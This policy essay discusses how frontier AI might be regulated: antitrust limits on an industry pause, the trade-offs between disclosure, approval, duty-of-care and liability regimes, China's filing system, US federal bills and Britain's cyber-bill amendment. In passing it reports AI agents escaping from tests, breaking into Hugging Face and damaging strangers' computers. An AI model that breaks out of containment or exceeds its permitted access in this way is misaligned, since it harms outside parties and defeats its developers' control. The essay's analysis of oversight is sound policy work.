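
In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"). But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models could count as a limit on output, so a court might never consider whether it made anyone safer.

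Felstead compares several versions of a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product |
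| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, because they promise to restrict supply |

The features that would make a pause work, such as binding promises, checks on rivals and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who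 need not follow federal enforcement policy.

Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's original call for a slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. They also allege that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They will have to prove an agreement, and public support for a rival's essay may not be enough.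 The court had not certified the case as a class action by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Proposed exemptions

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

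In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to cooperation but also doubts that companies need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The uncertainty may still discourage useful cooperation. Federal authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason they don't work together more. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance, which the Mercatus Center welcomed. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a court should weigh the benefits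 of a pause instead of condemning it automatically.

Guidance or a narrow waiver seems enough for most technical cooperation. Two developers can compare ways of detecting whether a model recognises a test without discussing prices or release dates. A broad exemption is much harder to justify, especially alongside rules that make entry expensive. Ferguson's suspicion is most persuasive about that combination, because the established companies could then agree to compete less while newcomers struggled to challenge them.

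Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Companies would then be obeying a binding law rather than conspiring, and public officials would decide when they had to stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

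## Choosing a legal form: voluntary testing, disclosure, approval or a duty to prevent harm

A law that ordered developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability would solve most of their antitrust problem, but oversight can take other forms. A government can also ask developers to cooperate, make them disclose what they know, require permission before release, impose a general duty to prevent harm, or leave the courts to deal with harm after it occurs. These forms differ mainly in when the law begins to apply and who decides whether to release a model.

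| Form | What triggers it | Who decides on release | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer's consent | The developer | Staff time for testing | The developer refuses access or ignores advice |
| Compulsory disclosure | A release, an incident or a fixed date | The developer | Writing reports, and officials to read them | Reports are vague, or the law defines the trigger too narrowly |
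| Approval or filing before release | A plan to release a covered model | The regulator | Delay and specialist staff | The regulator tests for the wrong thing or holds up safe models |
| General duty to prevent harm | A foreseeable risk | The developer, subject to a regulator or court | Uncertainty about how much is enough | Nobody knows what the duty requires until a case tests it |
| Liability after harm | An injury or a loss | The developer | Damages, insurance and litigation | The victim can't prove the cause, or the developer can't pay |

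Most laws mix these forms. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, while the EU adds duties to test models and reduce risks.

### A dangerous capability two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June its testers find that the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in eight attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for its predecessor. The company's filters stop most but not all requests for such attacks. Building better filters would delay the release by six weeks and cost the company $120 million in sales. A rival is about to release a similar model.

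Under voluntary commitments, the company might call the UK's AI Security Institute, which could confirm the result within days and recommend waiting. The company would weigh that advice against $120 million and the rival's launch. It might well wait, since an attack on a hospital would also damage its reputation, but it could legally release the model anyway, or never contact the institute. Britain has tried this approach since October 2023, when the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit. Some developers did not cooperate fully, and the following year a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at the summit, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

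A disclosure law like California's would hold the company to its own safety framework and make it publish a summary of its risk assessment at release. If the framework only required the company to "consider" a delay, the company could publish the finding and release the model on schedule. The hospitals would then learn about the danger on the same day as the attackers. A duty to report incidents wouldn't help either, because no incident has occurred yet.

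Approval would take the decision to release a model away from the company. Under a licence, the company could release nothing until the regulator approved it. Under a filing system with a waiting period, it could release the model unless the regulator objected in time. In either case, the finding of 1 June would outdate the test results in the company's application and almost certainly delay the 15 June launch. The rival would matter less, because it would need permission too.

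This protection takes many skilled people. If reviewing one model occupies ten specialists for six weeks, it takes 60 weeks of work. A team of forty, about the size of the AI Office's safety unit, with each person working 45 weeks a year, could review:

40 × 45 ÷ 60 = 30 models a year

The team would have no time left for investigations. Officials would also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster but would seldom notice if a useful one arrived late. If the rule applied only at release, the company's own staff could keep using the model while it awaited approval.

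A general duty to prevent harm leaves the first decision with the company but makes a careless decision illegal even if nobody is hurt. Britain has regulated workplaces this way since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Roughly, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose an attack would do $20 billion of damage, and releasing the model now instead of in six weeks raises the chance of one by 1%. The expected damage is then:

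1% × $20 billion = $200 million

The company should wait, because the delay costs only $120 million. But if the added chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is $20 million and the delay costs six times as much. A court would then have to decide whether six times is "grossly" disproportionate. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten, so the company's lawyers could probably find one who supported releasing the model. The duty would work much better if an official could also order a pause, as safety inspectors can when they find a dangerous machine.

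On 1 June, liability can influence the company only by making it fear a later lawsuit. The testers' report would become evidence if a hospital sued, which might persuade the company to wait but might also persuade its competitors not to run such tests. Liability is also too weak a deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company owns. If the company is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of such damage gives it an expected loss of $50 million. It would save money by releasing the model, even though the expected damage to everyone is four times as large. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, but an insurer would have to estimate the same uncertain probability.

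The best option for this scenario is probably to require developers to tell a regulator immediately, and in confidence, about any dangerous finding, and to let the regulator order a short pause. Officials would examine only the models whose developers had reported a danger, and they could warn the hospitals before the attackers knew. A developer could avoid the duty by not testing for dangers, so the law would also have to require the tests.

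### What China's filing system has done

China has the most experience with review before release. Under its Interim Measures of August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, the company must satisfy provincial and then national officials before it launches, so the filing works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for it suggests only record-keeping. A company that builds an app on another company's already filed model can usually go through a simpler local registration.

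The February 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* set out what a company had to show. It listed 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last requirement is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

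A 95% refusal rate may be enough for a government that wants to keep ordinary users away from forbidden topics. It is a poor defence against a determined attacker. If each new wording of a dangerous request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The system has delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the first approvals. It hasn't kept most companies out, though. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. The agency publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies failed, gave up or changed their models to pass.

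There is little public evidence about whether filing has prevented serious misuse. In the hospital scenario, a Chinese developer's model might pass the content tests and still be able to hack. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so it is unclear whether they cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download. China has shown that a government can review hundreds of services before release, at least when the test is a standard list of questions that companies can mostly run themselves, but testing for dangerous abilities takes far more expertise.

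### Three federal bills and a developer's plan

No American law requires federal approval for a model, but the idea has reached Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei's November plan for federal legislation overlaps with them.

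| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Effect in the hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The company could probably release the model unless the regulator blocked it |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The company would have to wait for permission |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | An evaluator might learn of the finding on 1 June |
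| Amodei's plan | Compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training | An evaluator might learn of it, possibly while training was still under way |

The right-hand column is an inference from short descriptions of the proposals, and the details of each bill could change it. The MONITOR Act is the closest to a licence and would put the strictest control on release, but approval at that stage comes too late for a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

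Amodei's plan deals more directly with that problem. Under it, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in its own research to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, and developers might have released several more generations of models by then.

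The draft's liability rule suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If an agent escaped from a test and damaged a stranger's computers, as in the incidents of July 2026, the victim would have a claim without proving that anyone intended the break-in. The developer would have a possible defence if a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, because it could argue that the attack was the criminal's action and not the model's.

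The other dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

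The best argument for overriding state laws is that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, but how hard depends on the legal form. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can send both states the same report within 72 hours. Approval rules are harder to reconcile, since one state might permit a model that another forbids, and a developer can't easily keep an online service out of a single state. There is therefore a reasonable case for making approval a federal decision, but a much weaker one for abolishing state disclosure rules, particularly while Congress has nothing to replace them with.

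RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that a panel of experts considered eleven kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts had limited optimism about most of them and grew more sceptical as the study went on. The findings suggest that comprehensive US federal action is unlikely soon and that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary measures. They also suggest that structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws could help in a more modest way.

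### Britain's path to the October amendment

Britain has spent almost three years deciding whether to move beyond voluntary testing. In February 2024, the Conservative government said it would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough and it had found a targeted way to reduce the risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes these conditions in *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

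Labour promised binding rules and won the election that July. Later that year, the Tony Blair Institute said the new government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of the most advanced AI. No such bill had appeared by May 2026, and that month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, did not include one.

That left the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and drinking water. About a week after the speech, an MP asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with the hacking ability of new AI models. The government replied that it would keep the matter under review and that the bill already covered data centres, according to the UK Parliament record.

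The pressure increased after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers went further and supported a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the government rejected it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

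The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave mixed signals. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told a committee chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer said this overstated the position, because rights holders generally enforce copyright through civil lawsuits. Copyright law would also do nothing about a dangerous model that a company trained abroad and sold to British customers.

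On 12 October the minister announced that the government was considering changes to the cyber bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan wrote that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks, and mentioned near-miss reporting, which would cover some incidents that laws based on actual injury leave out. The government tabled an amendment a week after the announcement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to supply the details.

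In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers much more power, letting them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make them run tests, and punish those that refused. A developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. That seems a fair complaint about such a broad power, even for people who want the government to have it.

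The amendment therefore leaves open which legal form Britain will use. Ministers could later write regulations that require only incident reports, or ones that amount to compulsory testing. On Smith's reading, the amendment applies when an essential service uses a model. In the hospital scenario, no hospital uses the new model two weeks before release, so the developer might be covered only if one of its older models was already in use.

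The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Liability may change separately, as the October budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this promise the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government.

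The case for legislation now looks strong by the standards of 2024. Some developers have withheld access, agents have escaped from tests, and no existing law clearly lets the government see a model before release. The hardest condition to meet is a targeted remedy, which two parliamentary committees have tried to supply.

### What the two committees recommended

In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, prior approval for high-risk activities, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) says the committee made 20 recommendations and gave the government two months to reply. One recommendation would place duties of due diligence on developers as well as deployers, and another would ban AI that infers people's emotions.

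This plan mostly concerns unfair treatment by AI, such as software flagging workers for discipline without good reason. Requiring approval for particular high-risk uses would help the people affected more than a hacking test would. Such approval would probably do little in the hospital scenario, because the developer has no particular use in mind.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, concentrates on the most capable models. It praises the AI Security Institute but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree. It identifies ten gaps in British law. The table matches each with the legal form that seems to address it most directly.

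| Gap in British law | Legal form that addresses it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Needed for approval and for a duty to prevent harm |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Compulsory testing |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Compulsory testing or audits |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Duty to prevent harm |
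| No safety evidence before release | Approval or filing |
| No compulsory incident reports | Disclosure |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Approval, or orders to stop |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Approval |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Liability |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure |

Each legal form fills less than half of these gaps, which supports the committee's view that Britain may need several approaches together. The committee lists targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

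The statutory duty is the most ambitious of the domestic measures, because it could cover dangers that Parliament hasn't thought of. It also depends heavily on closing the first gap, because a developer told to "prevent harm" needs to know whether a 0.1% chance of a hospital attack is acceptable. The committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should answer such questions. Criminal penalties would add the least in the hospital scenario, since breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime.

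The government has been most supportive of the international approach. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and he plans to pursue a global code when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement among countries would cover developers that British law can't reach, but it may take years, and Britain would still need a domestic law to enforce it.

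### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law on the most advanced AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain might regulate and then lose access to the best models. He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

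Access to new models is valuable to Britain, which has no leading developer of its own. Narayan told Parliament that AI had helped to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments in two government pilot programmes. If a new model reached British defenders a month late, attackers elsewhere could use it against them in the meantime.

There is little evidence that a law would cut off access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no dedicated AI law, so something else must explain most of its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or ordinary commercial planning. Even if EU regulation caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it affected 4% of releases. However, the figures combine short delays with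 complete refusals, and the affected releases could include important models. The effect may also grow, because the AI Office has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

A country can regulate the sale of AI models on its own, although it cannot slow AI development alone, because a British law could not stop a training run in Texas. The EU, California and China all have rules for selling models, and the largest American developers still sell in Europe. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answered the claim that no country can act alone by saying that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The British market is smaller than the EU's, so developers would give up less by leaving it. But a developer that already complies with the EU's rules would save very little by withdrawing from a country that had copied them.

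Constantin, citing a report in The Guardian, says officials also fear that a new regulator could lead American developers to stop giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models. This is more plausible than developers withdrawing from the British market, because a developer loses no customers by declining to show Britain an unfinished model and might prefer not to show one to an agency that could punish it. Britain could reduce the risk by keeping the institute separate from the regulator, although the two would then need rules about what the institute could pass on. But if access lasts only while the government refrains from regulating, developers effectively have a veto over British law.

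The government's amendment is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. If Smith reads it correctly, ministers asked in October for power to inspect and test foreign developers' models, seven weeks before Reynolds warned that a legal duty to test could drive those models away. The two positions are compatible only if ministers intend to use the power narrowly.

How much access Britain would risk losing depends on the legal form it chose. Requirements to report incidents and protect whistleblowers would add almost nothing to what a developer already does for the EU and California, and would give it no good reason to leave. A separate British licence that took two months would delay every release, and some developers would probably launch elsewhere first. Reynolds's objection is a serious argument against that kind of approval, but most of the gaps that the business committee identified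 could be closed without it.
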